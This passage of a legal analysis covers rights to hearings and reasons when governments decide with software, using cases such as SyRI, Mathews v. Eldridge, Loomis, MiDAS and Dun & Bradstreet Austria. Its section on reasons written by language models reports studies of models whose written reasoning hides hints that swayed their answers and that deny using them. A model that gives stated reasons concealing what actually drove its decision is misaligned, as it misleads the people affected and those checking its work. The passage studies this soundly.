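The best-known application of the Convention to automated government is a Dutch court's ruling on SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system for detecting benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Legislation from 2014 allowed public bodies to pool up to 17 categories of data, including records of work, benefits, taxes, property, debts and education. An intermediary replaced people's names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the identities of those who matched and passed them to the labour inspectorate for further analysis. The inspectorate could issue a risk report marking a person as worth investigating.

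A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and important aim and that new technology could serve it. But they held that a state using such technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance, and that the legislation was not transparent and verifiable enough to do so.

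The government had kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check the government's assurance that SyRI did not use self-learning methods. They also could not tell whether the system discriminated, which worried them because authorities had used it only in so-called problem districts. People did not automatically learn that they were the subject of a risk report, so they had little opportunity to contest one.

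The court held that a risk report had a significant effect on private life, even though the report did not itself stop anyone's benefit. It did not need to decide whether the report was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 8 thus allowed the judges to examine the software's use in selecting people for investigation, which is a borderline case under Article 22.

The defect in SyRI was that nobody outside the government could verify how it worked. The claimants did not have to show that it had flagged anyone wrongly, and better predictions alone would not have fixed the defect. Accuracy could still matter in a future case, since an intrusion is easier to justify if it detects a lot of fraud.

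The Dutch constitution forbids courts to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional but requires them to set aside legislation that conflicts with directly binding treaty provisions. The court could therefore set aside the SyRI legislation. The government did not appeal. The ruling did not prohibit fraud-detection software or require a human decision-maker. It is a first-instance judgment that does not bind courts in other countries, and a statute that published its indicators, provided for independent checks and notified the people concerned might survive the same test.

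### A fraud flag under the three treaties

Suppose a city's statistical model flags a tenant who receives housing benefit because her flat uses very little water. In past cases, low consumption often meant that the claimant lived elsewhere. Her usage is low because she has spent two months in hospital. An official suspends the benefit and asks her for proof of residence. Both newer treaties are in force in her country, and no law specifically authorises automated suspensions.

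How much she gains from these treaties depends on the software and the official's role. If the city had used a fixed rule, such as flagging every flat whose consumption fell below a certain level, instead of a model, the Framework Convention would probably not apply.

| | Fixed rule, official signs without checking | Statistical model, official signs without checking | Statistical model, official examines the file |
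|---|---|---|---|
| Right to have her views considered (Convention 108+) | Probably | Probably | No |
| Right to know the reasoning (Convention 108+) | On request | On request | On request |
| Information for contesting the decision (Framework Convention) | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the score substantially informed the decision |

The right to know the reasoning is the most useful one to her. Once she learns that water consumption raised her score, she can send in the hospital records. A right to correct her data would not help, because the water reading was accurate and only the inference from it was wrong. But she has to know about the processing before she can ask for the reasoning. Convention 108+ normally requires authorities to inform people about the processing of their data, but not when the data come from another source and a law expressly prescribes the processing. If a statute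 orders the water company to supply its readings, the city may not have to tell her about the match in advance. It might also invoke Article 11 to withhold the indicators.

Under the Framework Convention, the city should give her enough information to contest the suspension, even if the official took a real part in the decision. National law determines how she receives that information and which authority hears her complaint.

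The European Convention on Human Rights applies regardless of which software the city used or what the official did. Article 6 lets her ask a court to establish where she lives. Article 8 lets her argue, as the claimants did in the SyRI case, that the legislation behind the data match lacks adequate safeguards. Article 13 entitles her to an effective remedy for that complaint, which restoring the benefit would not necessarily provide. She could apply to the European Court of Human Rights only after exhausting domestic remedies, which might take years.

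## The right to be heard and the due-process balancing test

American courts derive the right to be heard from the Constitution's two due-process clauses, the Fifth Amendment's for the federal government and the Fourteenth Amendment's for the states. Neither clause mentions hearings, so judges have had to decide when the government must offer one and what it must include. They still rely mostly on two Supreme Court rulings from the 1970s about benefit payments, which they now apply to decisions made with software.

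### A hearing before the payments stop

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who thought someone no longer qualified for welfare discussed the doubts with the recipient and then recommended ending payments. If a supervisor agreed, the city sent a letter with its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and could add a written statement. If that official confirmed the decision, payments stopped immediately. The recipient could appear before an independent hearing officer, question witnesses and recover the lost payments only after payments had stopped.

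The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a hearing after welfare payments stop comes too late. Due process applied because welfare was a statutory entitlement for those who qualified, more like property than a gift. A person who loses welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing, and having to find money for food and rent makes it harder to fight the decision.

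Before stopping payments, the city therefore had to give timely notice with detailed reasons, and let the recipient present evidence orally and question opposing witnesses. The recipient could bring a lawyer, though the city did not have to provide one. An impartial official who had taken no part in the original decision had to base the new decision on the evidence from the hearing and give brief reasons. The Court required an oral hearing because many recipients could not write effectively, and because people who appear in person can respond to whatever seems to trouble the decision-maker. An online form has the same weakness as a written statement, since it collects answers only to the questions its designer foresaw.

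Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, with little chance of getting the money back. He also thought the majority had weighed the recipient's interest against the government's without any guidance from the constitutional text, so nobody could predict how courts would decide later cases.

### The three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*

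The Court reached the opposite result when it next weighed these interests. George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a back condition. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it believed his disability had ended. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency stopped his benefits. He could have had a hearing afterward, but he sued, arguing that he was entitled to one before his benefits stopped.

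In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled against him and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

On the first factor, disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court expected a mistaken termination to do less harm than in *Goldberg*. On the second, most disability decisions turn on medical reports, which doctors can present well in writing, and Eldridge's representative could see the whole file. On the third, the state would have to pay for more hearings and keep paying people who had recovered. The Court added that these costs might reduce the money available for people who did qualify.

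The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Among people who appealed after an internal reconsideration, 58.6% won. Among all terminations, the reversal rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% after excluding mistakes that the quicker reconsideration had already corrected. All these figures describe the same system, and an authority defending its software can similarly choose the denominator that suits its case.

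### The test as an inequality

Lawyers often express the three factors as a comparison of costs and benefits. Let *p*₀ be the error rate under the existing procedure, *p*₁ the error rate with a further safeguard, *L* the loss from an error and *C* the cost of the safeguard per case. The safeguard is due when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that wrongly losing a benefit costs a person $6,000 and that a hearing costs the state $300. In one office, officials make the decisions, and hearings would correct more than half of their mistakes. In another office, better software has already eliminated most mistakes.

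| | Errors without a hearing | Errors with a hearing | Loss avoided per case | Cost per case | Hearing due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 10% | 4% | $360 | $300 | Yes |
| Better software | 2% | 1% | $60 | $300 | No |

A hearing breaks even if it lowers the error rate by five percentage points, because $300 is 5% of $6,000. On this reading of due process, the right to be heard weakens as the software becomes more accurate, because once the software is wrong in fewer than 5% of cases, even a hearing that corrected every mistake would fail the test.

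This calculation assumes that everyone has a hearing. In practice, people have to ask for one, and those with good grounds are more likely to do so. Suppose the better software makes 100,000 decisions and 5,000 people request hearings, including all of the 1,000 whose errors a hearing would correct. The hearings cost $1.5 million and avoid $6 million in losses, so they easily pass the test. They would fail only if more than 20,000 people asked. The *Mathews* Court expected that people would request hearings in most cases if their benefits continued until the decision, which would remove much of the saving from holding hearings only on request. An authority that uses accurate software may have a better argument against paying benefits during an appeal than against holding hearings at all.

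The safeguard could also be software testing instead of a hearing. Testing might cost $2 million, or $20 for each of the 100,000 decisions, and would pay for itself if it reduced the error rate by a third of a percentage point. When one fault in the code produces thousands of wrong decisions, testing can correct them together, including decisions about people who would never have appealed.

Judge Richard Posner used this kind of cost-benefit reasoning in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), in which a federal appeals court upheld parking-ticket hearings that the police officer who wrote the ticket did not have to attend. But the inequality simplifies the law. The Supreme Court said that financial cost alone does not control the outcome, and it gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the officials who designed the procedure.

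### What the balancing leaves out

A single figure for the loss does not show how much its effects vary from person to person. In his dissent in *Mathews*, Justice Brennan noted that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family had to sleep in one bed. The majority's assumption that disabled workers would usually have other resources did not hold for them.

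Averages can also hide groups for whom the software works badly. An error rate of about 2% could mean that 3% of recipients, say those with irregular work, face a rate of 40% while everyone else faces 0.8%. A hearing would be worth its cost for the first group but not for the second. The Court explicitly designed procedural rules for typical cases rather than rare exceptions. This was easier to defend when nobody could identify the exceptions in advance. An authority with good data can often identify them, and could offer hearings to the people whose cases its software is most likely to get wrong.

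Courts apply the balancing test only if the state threatens an interest that the Constitution protects. A welfare recipient has a property interest in continued payments, but a foreigner applying for a visa from abroad generally has no due-process claim, no matter how unreliable the software is. The inequality also gives no weight to a hearing that doesn't change the outcome, although some people value being heard for its own sake.

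### Is a model a rule or a judgement?

People have no constitutional right to a personal hearing on a general rule, such as the income limit for a benefit. The Supreme Court distinguished such rules from decisions about particular people in two cases about property taxes in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners along a street for paving it and apportioned the cost among their plots. The owners could file written objections, but the Court held that they were also entitled to argue their case in person and, if necessary, present evidence. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%, and the Court required no hearing. Justice Holmes explained that when a rule applies to a large number of people, they cannot all have a direct voice in making it, and that they are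 protected by their power over those who do.

*Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) applied a similar distinction to standardised benefit decisions. The Social Security Administration had published a grid that used a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience to determine whether suitable jobs existed in the national economy. Vocational experts had previously testified about this in individual cases. The Court held that the Social Security Act allowed the agency to settle the general question once, by regulation. Claimants still had a hearing about their own abilities and could offer evidence that the grid did not apply to them.

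A statistical model resembles the grid in that its weights are fixed before the person applies and are the same for everyone. If the weights are a rule, *Bi-Metallic* suggests that nobody has a right to a hearing about them. But the agency had published its grid after public rule-making, whereas authorities often buy a model from a company that keeps the weights secret, so voters cannot hold anyone to account for them. The output also looks like a finding about one person, for example that this defendant is likely to reoffend, and *Londoner* allows people to answer that kind of claim.

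The best answer is to treat the parts of the model's work separately. The general weights are rule-like, and public consultation and testing suit them better than thousands of separate hearings. The data about a person are individual facts, which that person should be able to correct. Whether the general pattern applies to that person is also an individual question. The tenant flagged for low water consumption while she was in hospital needs a chance to show that the usual pattern does not apply to her, as claimants could with the grid. A language model that drafts a decision from a case file is less like a rule, because nobody can list in advance the weight it will give each fact.

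### Idaho's budget tool

The fullest application of *Mathews* to software concerns adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. They qualify for institutional care but live at home or in the community, supported by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In a suit filed in 2012, the ACLU of Idaho's *class action complaint* alleged that the state had cut some of their budgets by as much as 42% without explanation.

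*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the software set a budget. An assessor visited the person, filled in a form of about six pages and entered the answers into a computer. The software started from a constant and adjusted it for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation and made further adjustments to reach the final figure.

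The state started with 3,512 past records to build the tool but used only 733. Many of the others had missing or unbelievable data, including a budget of $24 million for one person. State employees estimated that the tool gave between 10% and 15% of participants too little. Before the state abolished the procedure for reconsidering budgets by hand, officials increased 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. Like Eldridge's figures, this rate probably overstates the error in the whole programme, because people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask for reconsideration.

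The state argued that calculating a lower budget did not yet deprive anyone of property. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, nevertheless upheld an order in 2015 that blocked cuts without proper notice, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). That left the quality of the appeals, and the district court found several defects:

- Participants had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", but neither the statute nor the agency defined the phrase.
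- They could look at the booklet in which the assessor had scored them but not use it at the hearing, because its publisher feared for its copyright. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.
- Almost 39% had no legal guardian, and the state did not ensure that anyone helped them appeal.

The court applied the three factors and ordered written standards, access to the relevant parts of the booklet, and a plan to secure a competent helper for each participant before any cut. The copyright concern did not outweigh the risk of error, since the court could restrict how people used the material. The court also held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of property arbitrarily, and ordered the state to improve the tool and test it regularly.

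The parties settled, and the state chose a new assessment to replace the tool, but the organisation that had created the new assessment refused to release the user's manual to participants. The court sided with the participants, and the organisation stopped working with Idaho. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the same court held the state in civil contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. The judge accepted that the state had made serious efforts but found that compliance had not been impossible. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, last updated in November 2025, the state had still not introduced a fair new system. Meanwhile, the settlement allowed participants to keep their older budgets if these were higher.

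### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. The company SAS calculated the ratings with software that it kept secret even from the district. SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and anyone whose result was below −2 fell into the lowest group. A teacher at −2.01 and one at −1.99 received different ratings, although the difference was meaningless. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

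The teachers' union and individual teachers sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. An expert who had much greater access than teachers did could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not audit them. The district also refused to correct an individual score after finding a mistake, because recalculating it would mean paying to reanalyze the whole district and might change other teachers' results. The judge relied on a 1982 case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the laboratory had destroyed them.

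The court rejected the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores measured teaching too poorly for their use to be rational. The Constitution allows governments to use imprecise measures. The teachers had a plausible right to check whether SAS had calculated the score correctly, but no right to a score that measured good teaching. This limits what a hearing can achieve when a model works as designed but the design is weak.

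The court only refused to dismiss the procedural claim before trial, so its ruling was not a final judgment. Education Week (2017) reported that the parties settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston's teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

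### Loomis and the risk score

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had less success. Prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included his scores from COMPAS, commercial software that compares an offender's record and interview answers with data about other offenders. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision when ruling out probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

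Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score described a group rather than him, and that the software improperly considered gender. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as other independent factors support the decision. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the court accepted that including gender made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often. The court also warned judges about research on the software's relationship with race and noted that Wisconsin had not tested it on its own population, as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

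In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq reads the judgment as ruling out full automation of such decisions. But the judgment gives the defendant little to use at a hearing. He can correct his criminal record or his questionnaire answers, but he cannot find out how much each contributed to the score. Nor can the judge tell from a general warning whether this particular score is too high. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but a judge can hardly know how a case would have looked without a score he has already seen.

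The Houston court mentioned *Loomis* as a case about a factor that did not determine the outcome, which is the main legal difference between the two cases. The district's policies left a hearing officer little freedom to disregard a low score, whereas Loomis's judge could have disregarded his. A score's secrecy becomes a strong objection only if the defendant shows that the score decided the outcome. Much the same problem of proof arises after *SCHUFA*.

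### Michigan's fraud software

None of these systems was as inaccurate as MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used from October 2013 to find fraud. The software looked for discrepancies between claimants' statements and employers' records. One of its methods spread a person's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using, and allowed ten days for a reply. If none arrived, the system could find the person guilty of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

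In an early state review, 20,965 of the 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone (93%) were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 put the error rate at 85% among 40,195 fully automated findings. Among a further 22,589 in which an employee had taken some part, the rate was lower but still high, at 44%. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure what the employees contributed.

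With error rates like these, the balancing test is easy to apply. If each mistake cost someone $6,000 and a hearing corrected only one mistake in ten, hearings would reduce an 85% error rate by 8.5 percentage points, saving an average of $510 per case. Michigan's law already gave people ways to respond and appeal, but many did not learn of the accusation until the agency took their money.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed claimants to pursue a due-process claim against agency officials. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution's due-process guarantee. The state agreed to settle for $20 million later that year. Damages change the balance for the next government because it would have to pay part of the loss that the test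 otherwise leaves with the individual.

### The European right to be heard

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. It applies to the EU's own institutions, but the Court of Justice requires the same of national authorities, as a general principle, when they act within the scope of EU law.

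In EU law, unlike American law, an authority that wants to restrict the right to be heard must justify the restriction as proportionate, and the person does not have to show that a hearing is worth its cost. In *Kamino International Logistics* (2014), a Dutch customs case, the Court nevertheless held that a breach leads to annulment only if the outcome could have been different without it. The accuracy of the decision therefore matters when the court decides the remedy. If software applied the law correctly to undisputed facts, a person who had no hearing might establish a breach of the right but still owe the money.

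### Do people feel heard by a machine?

Courts justify hearings partly on the ground that being heard makes people feel fairly treated. Psychologists have shown that it can do so even when it cannot change the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), had students work towards a goal set by an experimenter. Some could comment before he set the goal, some only after he had announced it, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the goal still rated it fairer than those who could not comment did.

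In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether people need a human judge to consider a legal proceeding fair. Their American participants read about legal proceedings before either a human or an AI judge, with or without a hearing, and with decisions that were easier or harder to interpret. They generally considered the human proceedings fairer. A hearing and an interpretable decision made the AI proceedings seem fairer, and in some circumstances participants rated an AI judge no less fair than a human one.

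More surprisingly, the gap came mainly from participants' beliefs that a human judge would be more accurate and consider the case more thoroughly, and less from doubts about whether the machine let people speak or understood their perspective. If so, the preference for a human listener might weaken as people learn that a machine makes fewer mistakes. However, the participants judged imagined cases and had no benefit or liberty of their own at stake. The experiments also predate the spread of language models that can question a claimant and respond to the answers, so a hearing by a machine would be less hypothetical today.

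Perceived fairness is also an uncertain guide to what the state owes people. The students who spoke after the decision felt better about a consultation that could not affect it. A courteous chatbot that could not change the result could have the same effect in a welfare office. *Goldberg* would not allow this, because it requires the decision to rest on the evidence from the hearing.

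## The right to reasons

People can hardly prepare for a hearing if they do not know why an authority intends to refuse their claim. *Goldberg* therefore required detailed reasons in advance, and European administrative law generally requires reasons for adverse decisions. When software is involved, an authority can disclose a lot of information without giving the reason for its decision.

### Three answers to one refusal

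Suppose a country pays a housing allowance to people on low incomes. The statute adds a couple's incomes together and defines a couple as two people who run a household jointly and share its costs. A woman who lets a room to a lodger applies as a single person, and the office refuses. If she asks why, it could give her three different answers:

- **How the system works.** The software compares applications with the population register and insurance records. It estimates the probability that the applicant lives with a partner and treats anyone above 50% as part of a couple.
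- **Which facts drove the result.** Her estimate was 90%, because another adult has registered at her address and shares her car insurance policy.
- **Why the law supports it.** She and the lodger share the costs of a joint household, so they are a couple under the statute, and their combined income exceeds the limit.

Only the last answer is a legal reason, because it connects facts about her with a condition in the statute. It also shows her what to dispute, since sharing a car is not the same as sharing a household. The other two answers could be true even if the refusal was unlawful, because the statute does not exclude people with a score of 90%. A model may also use legally irrelevant facts, such as her age, which might improve the prediction but has no bearing in law on whether she is part of a couple.

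With rule-based software, the facts that determined the result can come close to a legal reason. For example, "Your income is €1,620 and the limit is €1,500" gives both the facts that determined the result and the legal reason for it, provided that the code matches the law.

### What administrative law requires

In Zußner and Wang's *Case 1* (2026), lawyers from several countries discuss an imaginary restaurant owner. A government website tells her she is not eligible for a €5,000 pandemic bonus, without indicating which condition she fails.

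German law requires authorities to give the main factual and legal reasons for a written or electronic decision. It has an exception for automated decisions, but the German contributors read it as covering only cases where the reasons are obvious. The restaurant owner would therefore be entitled to reasons. However, the authority could supply them during the court case, and the court would uphold the refusal if she turned out to be ineligible.

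French law is more specific about the software. The authority must mention that it used an algorithm, and the decision is void if it does not. Under a 2018 ruling of the Constitutional Council, it also cannot rely solely on a self-learning system that it does not control. On request, it must disclose the data and their source, the parameters and their weights as applied to that person, and the operations the software carried out. The housing applicant would learn from these disclosures which facts led to the result. To learn the legal reason, she would have to rely on the general duty to justify adverse decisions.

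### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The leading judgment on explanations under the GDPR is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that, despite the refusal, indicated very good credit.

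An Austrian court held in 2019 that this information was insufficient, but the agency added nothing. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected CK's application to do so, and she went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court thought the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

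The Court of Justice confirmed that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, however complex its software is. People must be able to understand which of their data it used and, as the Court added in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score it had sent her.

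Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure for his risk score in Wisconsin.

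The judgment covers only part of what people need when the state makes the decision. CK needed to know only how the agency had arrived at her rating, because a phone company does not have to cite a statute when it turns a customer away. A welfare office that explained its score just as well would still have to give the housing applicant a legal reason.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right does not normally apply if an official takes a meaningful part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, partly fills this gap. It applies when an authority or company bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and many that authorities use in policing, migration and the courts, but not those used in ordinary tax administration. The decision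 must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Such a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not specify whether the main elements include the legal reason. EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that the right may therefore have limited practical impact.

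Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a separate law from the bill that would amend the GDPR, postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That delay covers only three sections of Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page places in Chapter IX, under remedies. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists the general application date as unchanged.

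But the Act's transitional rule may delay the benefit to claimants. For high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III requirements apply, the Act binds operators only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Read literally, the rule also covers the duty to explain, so a welfare office could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 for its current software until 2030. A claimant could answer that the legislature deliberately exempted the remedy from the delay. The courts have not yet settled the question.

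### Knowable algorithms in Italy and open code in Spain

The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, developed its own requirements from general principles of administrative law. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, it ruled on software that had allocated teachers to schools under a national recruitment plan. The software had sent some teachers to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got posts they wanted. The court thought good administration called for automation when an authority had to sort large numbers of applications by fixed criteria. But it treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form, so people must be able to know the rule, and judges must be able to review it as fully as any other exercise of public power, including how the authority built the software and entered the data.

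In judgment 8473 of December 2019, the court added that an authority must accompany the technical formula with explanations that translate it into the underlying "legal rule". Such an explanation comes closer to a legal reason than anything in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The requirement works well for software that ranks teachers by points and preferences, because each line of code should correspond to a provision. The Italian contribution to Zußner and Wang notes that the courts seem to have found a solution only for rule-based software. A statistical model has no provision behind each weight, so an authority may have no legal rule to translate the formula into.

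In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to disclose the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency, had requested the code in 2018 after finding that the program turned down some eligible people. The government refused, and two lower courts agreed that disclosure would endanger intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court held that the state's intellectual property did not outweigh the public interest in checking how the program applied the law. On security, it reasoned that openness encourages careful design and lets outsiders find weaknesses.

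The Spanish ruling is compatible with the Court of Justice's view that a formula is not an adequate explanation, because the two rulings concern different readers. A widow who cannot get the discount needs an explanation of her own case, while an organisation with programmers can use the code to find a mistake that affects thousands of people. A language model's source code would reveal much less, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules.

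### Feature attributions and counterfactuals

Engineers have developed methods for finding out which facts drove a statistical model's result. A feature attribution assigns each fact a share of the result. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the facts that would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation for CK.

Suppose the housing model gives the following probabilities that an applicant lives with a partner.

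| | No shared insurance | Shared insurance |
|---|---|---|
| No other adult at the address | 10% | 20% |
| Another adult at the address | 30% | 90% |

The applicant has both characteristics, so the model gives her 90%, which is 80 percentage points more than it gives someone with neither. A common type of attribution, the Shapley value, adds the characteristics one at a time in every possible order and averages the increases for each. If the other adult is added first, that adds 20 points and the insurance then adds 60. If the insurance is added first, it adds 10 points and the other adult then adds 70. The averages are 45 points for the other adult and 35 for the insurance.

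These figures depend on the office comparing her with someone who lives alone. If it instead compares her with an applicant who has an ordinary lodger, and so another adult at the address but no shared insurance, the insurance accounts for the entire difference of 60 points. Both attributions describe the same model correctly, but each explains why her score is higher than a different applicant's.

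Counterfactuals can differ too. Her score would have been 20% without the other adult and 30% without the shared insurance. Either change would have brought her below the 50% threshold, so an authority can choose which one to tell her about. If she learns only that she would have qualified without another adult at the address, she might ask the lodger to leave to get an allowance she was already entitled to.

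A counterfactual tells people how to get a different result, which is most useful when the original decision was right. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) therefore argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods give people weak grounds for challenging a decision. One such method, LIME, slightly varies the facts of a case and fits a simple model to the results. It might show that asking for a larger loan would improve someone's chance of approval. That looks absurd and suggests that the lender's model is inaccurate for some similar applicants, but it does not prove that this applicant should have received the loan.

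They also point out that models with equal empirical support can give different predictions for the same person. If one model puts the housing applicant at 90% and an equally good one puts her at 40%, even a perfect explanation of the first would omit an important reason she lost, which is that the office happened to choose that model.

### Reasons written by language models

Unlike these methods, a language model given the application and the statute can write a refusal that cites the definition of a couple, applies it to the facts and reads like the work of a competent official. But something other than the stated reasons may have determined the result, such as the applicant's surname or a hostile note in the file.

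Researchers test this by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the model discloses it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Claude's reasoning was on average longer when it left out the hint, so length was not a sign of honesty.

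Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is A south of B?" and "Is B south of A?" Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible justification each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Stronger models were much more consistent, but their reasons can still be incomplete. The same Claude model did not mention most of the hints in Anthropic's experiment.

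How much written reasoning reveals also depends on the difficulty of the task. The evaluator METR repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with clues that took substantial calculation to use, and the models then nearly always worked through them in writing. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026) predicted models' final answers from their internal activity. On easier questions, which relied mostly on recall, the answer was often detectable long before it appeared in the written reasoning. The researchers could cut up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy, compared with 30% on difficult science questions. A routine benefit claim is probably closer to the easy questions. A surname or postcode can also influence a result without any calculation, so written reasons are least reliable for the influences that are central to discrimination law.

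Asking the model directly may not help. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden found that models denied relying on hints even when his experiments showed they had used them. The models in these studies are older than the best current ones, so the percentages may not carry over. An authority would need to test the model it uses.

### Officials rationalise too

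Defenders of automation reply that people are no better at explaining themselves. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson tested this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Position strongly affected the choice, with 40% choosing the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it. On this evidence, an official's account of what caused a decision deserves no more trust than a model's.

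The reply weakens the right to reasons less than it seems to, because courts seldom need to know what an official was thinking. If the statute leaves no discretion, whether the refusal is lawful depends on whether the housing applicant shares a household with her lodger, not on what prompted the decision. A judge can check this whether an official or a model wrote the reason.

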